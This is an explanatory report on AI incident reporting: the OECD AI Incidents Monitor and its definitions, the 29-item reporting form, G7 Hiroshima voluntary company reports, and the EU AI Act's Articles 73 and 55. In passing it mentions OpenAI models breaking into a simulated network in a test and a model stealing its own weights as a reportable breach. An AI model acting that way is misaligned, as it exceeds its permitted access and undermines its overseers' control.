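# The OECD AI Incidents Monitor and government rules for reporting AI incidents, including the EU AI Act

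## How the OECD came to define and track AI incidents (2019–2024)

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system leads to harm, such as a hiring program rejecting applicants because of their age or a driverless car hitting a cyclist. Incident reporting means recording such events and passing the records to people who can act on them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, has supplied many of the terms used in this work. The European Union, several US states and China have written their own reporting rules, some of them binding.

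The main purpose of reporting AI incidents is to stop the same failure from happening twice. A hospital that learns how a diagnostic tool went wrong elsewhere can check its own copy. This requires someone to find out why the tool failed, as well as report that it did. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a 2026 analysis by the research organisation GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure either reporting or independent investigation.

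People use the phrase "incident reporting" for three different things. A monitor is a collection of incidents that an outsider assembles, usually from the news, and the company behind the AI system need not take part or even know about it. A voluntary report is a company's own account, and the company decides whether to give one and what to include. A legal duty to report comes from a law that specifies who must tell which authority about which events, and by when. The absence of a report means something different in each case. If a monitor has no entry for a product, journalists may have missed the story. If a company has volunteered nothing, it may have chosen not to disclose an incident. If nothing has been reported under a legal duty, either no event met the threshold or somebody broke the law.

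The OECD runs the AI Incidents Monitor and the questionnaire for the G7's voluntary Hiroshima Process. It has also written a common 29-item reporting form, but it has not created any legal duties.

### The AI Principles and the expert group

The OECD was founded in 1961, and governments use it to compare policies and agree on standards. Its Council can adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain. It can also adopt Recommendations, which are political commitments that participating countries are expected to do their best to follow. On 22 May 2019 it adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), commonly known as the AI Principles, which was the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

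The text has five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI, on matters such as human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations for governments. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere, and eight had done so by December 2023, among them Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the 2024 revision, puts the total number of adherents at 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union.

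In November 2022, OECD staff presented a concept note on incident reporting to the member governments' working party on AI. In January 2023, the OECD formally set up an expert group on AI incidents to develop a common framework for reporting incidents and a monitor to track them. The group's four co-chairs came from the European Commission, the US standards institute NIST, the White House science office and the Jozef Stefan Institute, a research centre in Slovenia. The Commission had already proposed the EU AI Act, which included incident reporting. ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller joins OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Incidents* (2023), a press release from a Dutch organisation whose president had joined the group, describes the aim as aligning terminology before mandatory or voluntary reporting schemes took effect, and gives the AI Act as the example.

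The OECD released a beta version of the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) before it had settled on a definition of an AI incident. The release came in the same week as a stocktaking of existing definitions, dated 27 October 2023 (OECD, 2023). In a report to its Council the following April, the OECD (2024) described AIM as a "reality check" on whether the definition and the reporting framework would work in practice. AIM started with news reports because companies do not disclose many incidents publicly. In its launch post, the OECD called media reports "only the tip of the iceberg".

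### What counts as an incident

The definitions followed in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 standards, frameworks and laws, and they built the vocabulary on one distinction: whether harm has happened or only could happen. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, or of several together. The harm has to be of at least one of four kinds:

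- injury or other harm to people's health, mental health included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries covers finance and elections as well as physical networks;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses belong here.

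These categories are broad. Damage to a person's reputation from a fake image counts as a rights violation in the third category, while a company's damaged reputation or lost money counts as harm to property. Misuse counts, whether intentional or not. Harm can also occur before a system reaches the public, for instance if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected works.

Perset and Aranda then graded both halves by severity. The table applies their five levels to a hypothetical software system that sets the chlorine dose in a city's drinking water.

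| Level | What the definition requires | Invented event |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Listed harm could plausibly follow | The software orders a dose that would cause rashes, and an operator cancels it in time |
| Serious AI hazard | Death, other serious harm or a disaster could plausibly follow | The software orders a dose that could kill, and an operator cancels it in time |
| AI incident | Listed harm has happened | The milder overdose reaches the taps and forty people get rashes |
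| Serious AI incident | Death or other serious harm has happened | The stronger overdose reaches the taps and a resident dies |
| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources | Thousands fall ill, the hospitals fill up and the city has to ask its neighbours for water and doctors |

The same software fault can produce a serious hazard or a death, and the difference may be whether an operator was paying attention. People can therefore learn nearly as much from hazards as from incidents. Hazards are much harder to collect, though, because avoided harm, such as a cancelled order, rarely makes the news.

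The scale defines "serious" and "hazard" loosely. Perset and Aranda left the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction, arguing that it depends heavily on context. For infrastructure, they added that the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Read literally, that would exclude a long power cut that engineers eventually fixed, unless it also did serious harm of another kind. They counted AI-related risks as hazards to the extent that they could lead to incidents, which could plausibly include a great many risks.

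### How AIM turns news into entries

AIM now stands for AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the procedure in use since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news service, groups articles about the same happening into one "event" and tags it with topics. AIM retrieves the events with AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".
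2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, goes through the event summaries and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify the individual articles, this time from the articles' content, and the most common label wins. If an event came in as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
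4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and labels for such things as country, type of harm and people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, which AIM picks according to each outlet's rank in its own country.
5. Software compares the new summary with those already in the database and finds the ten closest. The o3-mini model judges whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, AIM creates a new entry.

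The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old. The OECD acknowledges that articles published after that window are likely to become a separate event, so an incident can be counted again when a lawsuit or court ruling brings new coverage. The process does not include fact-checking, and the OECD disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of the news reports.

On 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, up from about 13,664 on 28 February. That is a rise of about 21 a day. The methodology page gives an average of around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Part of the rise may be older material, because the OECD has been reprocessing its records from before November 2024, when it used older machine-learning techniques. Until that work is finished, a trend line that crosses that month combines counts made by two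 different methods.

Of twenty entries in the monitor dated 30 November or 1 December 2026, eight were hazards. Most of these were warnings or forecasts, such as a former OpenAI researcher's prediction of a collapse in asset prices, a ratings agency's stress test and the Danish central bank's concerns about cyber risk. One was a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. These entries are defensible because the definition covers anything that could plausibly lead to harm, but few people would call the data centre plan a near miss. There are also problems with the incident entries. One combined a breach of Canadian government networks with a test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated network in Britain, and a separate entry for the same day covered the Canadian breach alone. A February entry classed as an incident the case of two German students whom a university had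 barred from exam retakes for using AI. Another, on Tesla's plans for Europe, gave the start of production as "as early as 2024", which was already two years in the past.

The AI Incident Database (2026), which has human editors, adds far fewer entries than AIM. It added 109 incidents from the beginning of February to the end of April 2026, many of them older events that its editors had previously missed. At 21 entries a day, AIM would have added about 1,900. The comparison is rough because AIM's figure includes hazards, but hazards alone cannot explain so large a gap. Much of it must come from how each project decides what to include and when two stories describe the same event. Like AIM, the AI Incident Database relies largely on press coverage. TIME reported that the database's count rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and attributed part of the rise to greater media attention.

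AIM shows which AI harms the press is writing about and how that coverage changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. AIM is also a decent index for finding individual cases. It cannot show how often AI systems cause harm, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported and AIM has no measure of AI use to compare its count with. The OECD does publish incidents as a share of all AI news. That figure has fallen, but a surge in articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it just as safer products would.

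The OECD seems to have accepted the point. In February 2026 its page described AIM as a monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources"; by December the page called it an "automated media discourse monitor", and the entries no longer carried a severity label. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports that people submit through an open process. These submissions would add events that no newspaper covered.

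### The 2024 revision and the precedent of "AI system"

The Council revised the AI Principles on 3 May 2024, the month the definitions appeared. The 2019 text had required that AI systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, and the revision added security risks. It also added a clause that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. In its report to the Council, the OECD linked this clause to the debate about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023.

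The accountability principle was a single sentence in 2019. The revision moved two duties into it from the safety principle, to keep data and decisions traceable and to manage risk at every phase of a system's life. It also added that developers, suppliers and users should co-operate on risks where appropriate. Governments should now work within and across jurisdictions to make their AI rules "interoperable", a new term in the revision, which means the rules should fit together without having to be the same.

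The Recommendation does not use the word "incident" or call for anyone to notify an authority of harm. The closest provision is traceability, since a company that keeps records of its data and decisions can answer an inquiry after something goes wrong, but this does not involve routinely sending those records to a regulator. The incident definitions are in a separate paper that an OECD committee approved, not in the Principles, so adhering to the Recommendation does not commit a country to them.

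Terms from non-binding OECD texts can still enter binding law, as the definition of an "AI system" already had. The OECD Council updated that definition on 8 November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. The updated version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. According to the OECD, both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted this definition.

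For the term "incident", the borrowing began in the other direction, from the EU to the OECD. Perset and Aranda based their definition partly on the draft AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", and their annex reproduces the version that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. Their own definition of a serious incident is close to that version but not identical.

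## The OECD's common report form and the G7's voluntary company reports (2023–2026)

By May 2024 the OECD had defined an AI incident, but there was still no standard form for reporting one. In February 2025 the OECD published such a form, the common reporting framework. The same month, at the request of the G7 group of industrial democracies, it launched the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire for organisations that develop or use advanced AI. The common reporting framework describes a single event, such as a crash or a fraud, and anyone who knows about the event could fill it in. Organisations answer the Hiroshima questionnaire themselves, explaining how they manage AI risks in general, and could complete it in full without describing any incidents.

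### From 88 items to 29

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) drew 88 candidate items from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, AIM, and an OECD portal that collects product recalls from 47 jurisdictions. It sorted the items into eight groups, or "dimensions".

Perset and colleagues kept 29 items. Ten are "recurrent" items, which qualified automatically because they appeared in at least three of the four sources. These include the country, the industry and the people affected. Perset and colleagues used their judgement to choose the other 19, which they call "complementary" items, to cover essential details that the ten missed, such as who is submitting the report and how large the harm was.

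| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Example of an item kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Date of first known occurrence |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Type of harm |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Groups affected |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | How autonomously the system acted |
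| Other information | 6 | 3 | Steps to reproduce the incident |

The form includes only four of the 25 candidates about data and models, so an outsider can complete most of it, but an engineer will often learn little from it about why a system failed. Perset and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want further guidelines for questioning people with privileged access, such as a developer's staff, about causes and remedies.

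### The seven required items

Seven of the 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The other 22 are optional, so that reporting stays quick but people can add details they have. An authority that adopts the form can make more items mandatory.

The optional items include the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it. It may seem strange that a valid report need not identify the product, but the case with which the OECD introduced the form shows why. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* tells of a woman who believed that she was in contact with the actor Brad Pitt. Somebody had sent her deepfake videos and AI-generated images of him. Small requests for money followed, then larger ones, until she had paid 830,000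 euros. She might fill in the required items like this:

| Required item | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Title | Deepfake impersonation of Brad Pitt used in a romance fraud |
| Description | Someone posing as the actor used fake videos and images to win my trust, then asked for money until I had paid €830,000 |
| Relation of the AI system to the incident | Overreliance and intentional misuse: a fraudster used AI to create the videos and images |
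| Submitter | Her email address, and "I am an affected stakeholder" |
| Supporting material | The images, the messages and her bank records |
| Severity | Incident |
| Type of harm | Economic and psychological |

The victim probably didn't know which software made the videos, so a form that required a product name would have kept her from reporting them. But a regulator would need the name to tell whether ten such reports involved the same image generator or ten different ones.

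Two of her answers show why reports will be hard to compare. The form lists six possible links between an AI system and an incident, but it combines "overreliance and intentional misuse" in one option. Perset and colleagues' examples for that option are a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by an AI tool and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. The free-text explanation would distinguish the two cases, but a count of ticked boxes would not. Severity will also be hard to compare because the OECD left each jurisdiction to define "serious", so one country could class the loss of €830,000 as an incident and another as a serious incident.

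The OECD form's mandatory item on the submitter includes fields for an email address and affiliation, which could also deter some people from reporting, such as employees who want to report their own company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists the anonymity of reporters among seven design choices. The form does not cover several of the others, including who receives the report, who enforces the rules and what happens afterwards, so governments would have to decide these themselves.

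### Adoption of the form

Perset and colleagues planned to test the new form through AIM. The public would use the form to submit incidents to AIM, and AIM would tag its news-based entries with the same items. Neither plan seems to have made much progress. The OECD still lists public submissions among its plans for AIM, and AIM's entries no longer have a severity label, one of the form's seven required items.

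The OECD also encouraged national authorities to try the form. The form's entry in the OECD's policy database, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists it as active and non-binding and names no participating country. This is only weak evidence that no country uses the form, because a ministry could be using it without having told the OECD. But even the European Commission has separate templates for reports under the EU AI Act, although one of its officials co-chaired the expert group that developed the form.

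### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit in Japan, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. That December, the G7's digital ministers adopted a package that included the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Two of the code's 11 actions concern incidents. Under Action 2, developers should monitor their systems for incidents and misuse after release, and are encouraged to "maintain appropriate documentation of reported incidents". Under Action 4, they should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with industry, governments, civil society and academia.

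The code does not define an incident, set a deadline or name an authority to receive reports. Under the code, developers should share information with public authorities "as appropriate" and in a way that protects intellectual property. The G7 presented the code as guidance for developers to follow while governments worked out more lasting rules.

In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring how organisations applied the code and asked the OECD for a way to do so. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire between July and September that year. The OECD launched the final version in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

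The questionnaire in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections. The questions on incidents asked whether an organisation used incident reports to identify risks, let outsiders report problems to it, kept internal records of what it did about reported incidents, and shared information about incidents publicly. No question asked how many incidents the organisation had or what happened in them.

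### The first round of company reports

By early May 2025 the OECD had published 19 reports. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an independent review published by the Brookings Institution (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), counted 24 by late November. Japanese organisations wrote nine of them and American ones seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two each, while Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one apiece. Eighteen of the reporting organisations had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, according to the OECD (2025).

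The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models and ten combined the two approaches. A customer would have had trouble using the reports to compare how well suppliers handled incidents.

The reports were also vague on the points that matter most after an incident. Bogen and colleagues found that companies answering the questions on accountability and risk said little about how they assign responsibility or carry out remedies. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described their testing programmes but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether the programmes worked.

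Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something. But the answers from developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, suggest that giving little detail was also a choice. These companies face intense public scrutiny and have the staff to reply at length. Some wrote a good deal about their governance but were vague about how it works day to day, and others gave short answers that pointed to their own web pages. A company can rewrite those pages at any time, which makes it hard to check later what it had reported.

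### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It includes questions specific to model developers, application developers or deployers, as well as questions about AI agents. Many questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count answers as well as read them.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has more precise questions about incidents than version 1, which combined risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents, and rewards for people who disclose problems in one question. Organisations now state in a separate answer whether they receive incident reports from third parties, share them, do both or do neither. Those with such channels then mark whether regulators, users, researchers, the general public and other groups each have access always or only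 in some circumstances. Organisations are also asked how incident reports lead to corrective action. A company that answers truthfully can no longer use general statements about openness to obscure the fact that it only receives reports. The questions still cover channels and procedures, so the answers don't show how many incidents a company had or how serious they were.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by its launch. They included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which had both reported in 2025, were not on the list, though organisations can report without pledging. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) counts 31 reports submitted from June to September, compared with 25 published in 2025. The OECD had asked organisations that wanted to be in its next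 analysis to report by 1 September, but it now gives the cut-off as 15 January 2027.

*Governing agentic AI* (OECD, 2026) reports that 26 of the 31 organisations using the new format build or deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight described risk assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems the model can reach, as well as the model itself. These figures cover precautions rather than incidents, and they do not show whether the six organisations that reported no specific practices for identifying risks had none or did not mention them.

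### How version 2.0 maps onto EU duties

The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), a post by two civil society authors, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, argues that answering the Hiroshima questionnaire overlaps a good deal with complying with the EU AI Act. They cite a mapping by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, which compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the Act and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers, and that 58% of those have strong or partial alignment with it. A little under half of all the questions therefore align at least partially. The OECD published the post with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the organisation's official views.

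Ségerie and Salter identify two basic differences between the Hiroshima framework and EU regulation: the framework is voluntary, and its reports are public. They describe it as a complement to EU regulation, not a replacement, and say that a company that has gathered evidence for the EU can reuse much of it in a Hiroshima report. Nothing in their argument suggests that the reverse would work for incidents. A Hiroshima report describes how a company usually handles incidents, so publishing one does not notify a regulator that a particular incident has occurred.

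### The case for and against voluntary reporting

A voluntary scheme can start before legislators agree on rules. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their incident reporting before setting up their own schemes, because aligning it later would be costly and inefficient. The argument is sound, but for this to work, governments must use the common form while drafting their rules, and there is little sign that they did.

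Another advantage is that Hiroshima reporting is not confined to one jurisdiction, as a national law is. Any organisation based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI or a country that adheres to the OECD's AI Principles can submit a report. Fifty-seven countries have joined a group that supports the Hiroshima Process. Very few organisations have reported so far, however, and fewer than half of the 17 that served on the questionnaire's task force submitted a report in the first round.

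The OECD estimated that version 1 would take only three to four hours to complete, depending on how readily an organisation could gather the information. Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report can also benefit a company internally, by revealing gaps in its policies and making departments agree on who is responsible for what. These benefits do not depend on anyone outside the company reading the report.

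The main objection is that companies choose what to disclose and nobody checks it. Business at OECD, the lobby group that represents companies at the organisation, supports the framework and describes reporting as voluntary and "at the discretion of individual organizations". Each company attests that its own answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD lists reporting companies under a Hiroshima Process brand, but a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code, according to Inside Privacy's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices*. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 of the participating organisations encountered objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports, which would let outsiders compare companies more strictly, according to Bogen and colleagues.

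How much this objection matters depends on what the reports are for. A company that wants ideas for running a bug bounty can learn from a rival's report, even a flattering one. But when there is an incident, the company that knows most about the failure usually has the most to lose by disclosing it. Voluntary disclosure still sometimes works. GovAI credits limited, voluntary investigations of some of the 2026 agent incidents with concrete lessons for building safer systems, although their narrow scope left important questions open. But those companies chose what to open to investigation, and another company could have chosen to disclose nothing.

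Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state in their reports which parts an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found. They also suggest that governments and large customers take good reports into account when they award contracts. Audits would make the answers more trustworthy, and contracts would give companies a reason to provide them. The public would still not learn about an incident that a company had left out, unless the auditor had the right to look for it.

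## The EU AI Act's duties to report serious incidents (2024–2026)

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report them to market surveillance authorities, which are national regulators. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable general models, to report them to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. The duty for models has applied since August 2025. The duty for high-risk systems will have little practical effect before December 2027, because a 2026 amendment delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

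### How Article 73 works

A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use or the kind of product it belongs to. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating borrowers, as well as AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or another listed harm. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report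 as soon as it suspects a causal link. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states.

Two days is very little time to work out why software failed, so the provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, since a quick fix may destroy evidence. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a non-binding text from September 2025, lists software updates to the components involved, overwritten training data and modified log files among such alterations.

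A hospital or bank that uses an AI system will often see the harm before the provider does. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission proposes to read "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer, with the necessary adjustments. For example, a small employer could have to investigate another company's recruitment software without being able to inspect it.

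The authority must take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance regulation within seven days of receiving a report, which can include a recall. It must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports. It also leaves the first investigation to the company that built the system, which is a weakness if the company has reason to blame the user.

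### The EU and OECD definitions compared

The European Commission announced the draft guidance and a reporting template for high-risk systems on 26 September 2025. In the announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it named AIM and the common reporting framework as initiatives it sought to align with. In the draft, the Commission promises to align with the OECD "wherever possible" and reproduces the OECD's definitions of an AI incident and a serious AI incident in a footnote. A Commission official had co-chaired the OECD's expert group.

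| Element | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | OECD, serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Incident or malfunction of an AI system | One or more events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm |
| Health | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | The same, with groups of people also mentioned |
| Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | The same |
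| Rights | Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights |
| Other harm | Serious harm to property or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Harm that could have happened | Not included | Separate definitions of a hazard and a serious hazard |

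The OECD and EU clauses on health and infrastructure are almost identical. The EU's rights clause omits labour and intellectual property, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property and fair working conditions, which reduces the effect of the omission. The EU text also omits harm to communities. If AI-generated rumours turned two ethnic groups in a town against each other, the OECD could count the damage to the community itself, while an EU provider would need to find an injury, damaged property or an infringement of rights.

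The OECD and the European Commission use the word "incident" differently. Under the OECD's definition, an event is an AI incident only if it leads to harm. The Act does not define "incident" by itself, but the Commission's draft guidance describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance, such as a misclassification, a drop in accuracy or temporary downtime. An hour-long outage that harms nobody would therefore be an incident under the Commission's description but at most a hazard under the OECD's. The Act does not require providers to report such an outage, but anyone who merged EU and OECD records under the label "incident" would be counting two different things.

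The OECD and the Commission also treat misuse differently. The OECD counts all harm from misuse, whereas the Commission would require reports only when people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It would exclude harm caused by users' unexpected errors.

The largest difference is that Article 73 does not cover hazards. If an operator cancels a lethal dose of chlorine in time, the software's provider has nothing to report. The wording on widespread infringements includes conduct that is "likely" to harm people's shared interests, but the Commission's draft requires such an infringement to be a serious incident as well. Other EU laws are broader. The NIS2 directive on network security, for example, makes companies in important sectors report incidents that are capable of causing severe operational disruption, even if none follows. EU legislators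 could have written a similar clause for AI. The OECD's whole definition of a hazard would have been too broad to copy, but a duty to report only serious near misses would have been manageable.

### A misread scan and a refused loan

In one of the draft guidance's examples of indirect harm, software analyses a medical image incorrectly and leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. The software might miss a tumour, for instance, and the doctor might rely on that result, so the patient later needs a long hospital stay that earlier treatment would have prevented.

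The Commission's test of causation is whether the harm would have occurred, or would probably have occurred, without the error. In this case it probably would not have, so the error counts as a cause even though the doctor had a part in the decision. The harm also counts as serious, because the Commission's list includes conditions that require hospitalisation. The provider would therefore have at most 15 days to report, or 10 if the patient died.

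The manufacturer of the diagnostic software would probably not have to report the patient's injury under Article 73. Diagnostic software is normally a medical device, and providers of AI medical devices have to report only infringements of fundamental rights under that article. The manufacturer would report the injury under the EU's medical device rules instead. Article 73 would apply if, for example, the software missed tumours much more often in one ethnic group than in others and thereby broke EU discrimination law.

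In the draft's credit-scoring example, a system wrongly flags an applicant as unreliable, and the bank refuses a loan as a result. Nobody died and nothing was damaged, so the case can be reportable only under the rights clause. The Commission wants reports only of infringements on a large scale, which would exclude a single mistaken refusal but include a model that used postcodes and systematically rejected people from mostly minority neighbourhoods. The provider would have 15 days to report it, or two days if it amounted to a widespread infringement, for instance because the same operator was running the model in three member states at once.

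Banks already have to report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law for the financial sector. Article 73 requires providers subject to equivalent reporting rules to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Discrimination is such an infringement, so the provider of the postcode model would still have to report it.

The exception is harder to apply to critical infrastructure. The Commission's draft applies it to AI in electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, reasoning that NIS2 and a directive on critical entities already cover these sectors. Even under the exception, a provider would have to report a system that cut off power to poor districts first because it used data that tracked household income. But under the text of Article 73, the exception depends on whether the provider itself is subject to equivalent rules.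 A software company that sells to a water utility may not be, in which case the Act's wording would require it to report a poisoned water supply, even though the Commission's sector-based reading would exempt it. That reading would also leave little use for the two-day deadline for reporting infrastructure disruption.

### The narrow reading of rights and the complaints about vagueness

The rights clause of Article 3(49) is the only one without the word "serious". Read literally, it could require a provider to report a single unlawful loan refusal. The Commission argues for a narrow reading because Article 73 as a whole concerns serious incidents. It describes seriousness as a filter that spares authorities a flow of reports needing no action or attention.

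The worry is reasonable, especially as many national authorities are new. But the Commission has added a condition that the legislators left out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the law permits it. The condition is also a poor measure of how grave a violation is. If the police jailed one innocent person because of a false facial match, the violation would be grave but not large in scale. Discrimination is also often visible only across many cases, so a provider that treats each complaint as too small to report may be slow to notice the pattern.

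The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described many of the terms in the definition of a serious incident as undefined or vague, and noted broad criticism from industry about the confusion this causes for companies setting up reporting procedures. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article written before the Act was final, asked how anyone could assess uniformly whether an incident was serious.

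The draft guidance addresses some of these complaints. Under the draft, property damage is serious if it makes the property unusable for its intended purpose, and it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Disruption of infrastructure can count as irreversible even if engineers could eventually repair the damage. The Commission's examples include a power substation that would take years to replace and medical records that nobody can reliably restore. Other parts of the draft are vague or unfinished. One example of a serious disruption is "disruption in social and economic activities", which is broad enough to include a rail strike. Several lists end in placeholders, and the passage on when to contact the bodies that certify products breaks off before giving any criteria.

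### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c), which is much shorter than Article 73, requires providers to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report the relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so it has explained in separate guidelines how it applies the term to models.

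The details are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The experts assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. Companies do not have to follow the code and can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but they must still comply with Article 55.

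Commitment 9 of the code sets the following deadlines for a first report, except in exceptional circumstances. They run from the day on which the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), whether by an outsider or by the model itself;
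- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

In each case, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The cybersecurity category has no counterpart in Article 3(49), so a company that had not signed the code could argue that it had no legal duty to report a stolen model or a hacked server until one of the harms listed in the Act followed.

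The first report covers seven items, including the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company then updates it at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds any related patterns found in monitoring and a root cause analysis, which includes the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. An engineer could learn more from the final report than from the OECD's 29-item form.

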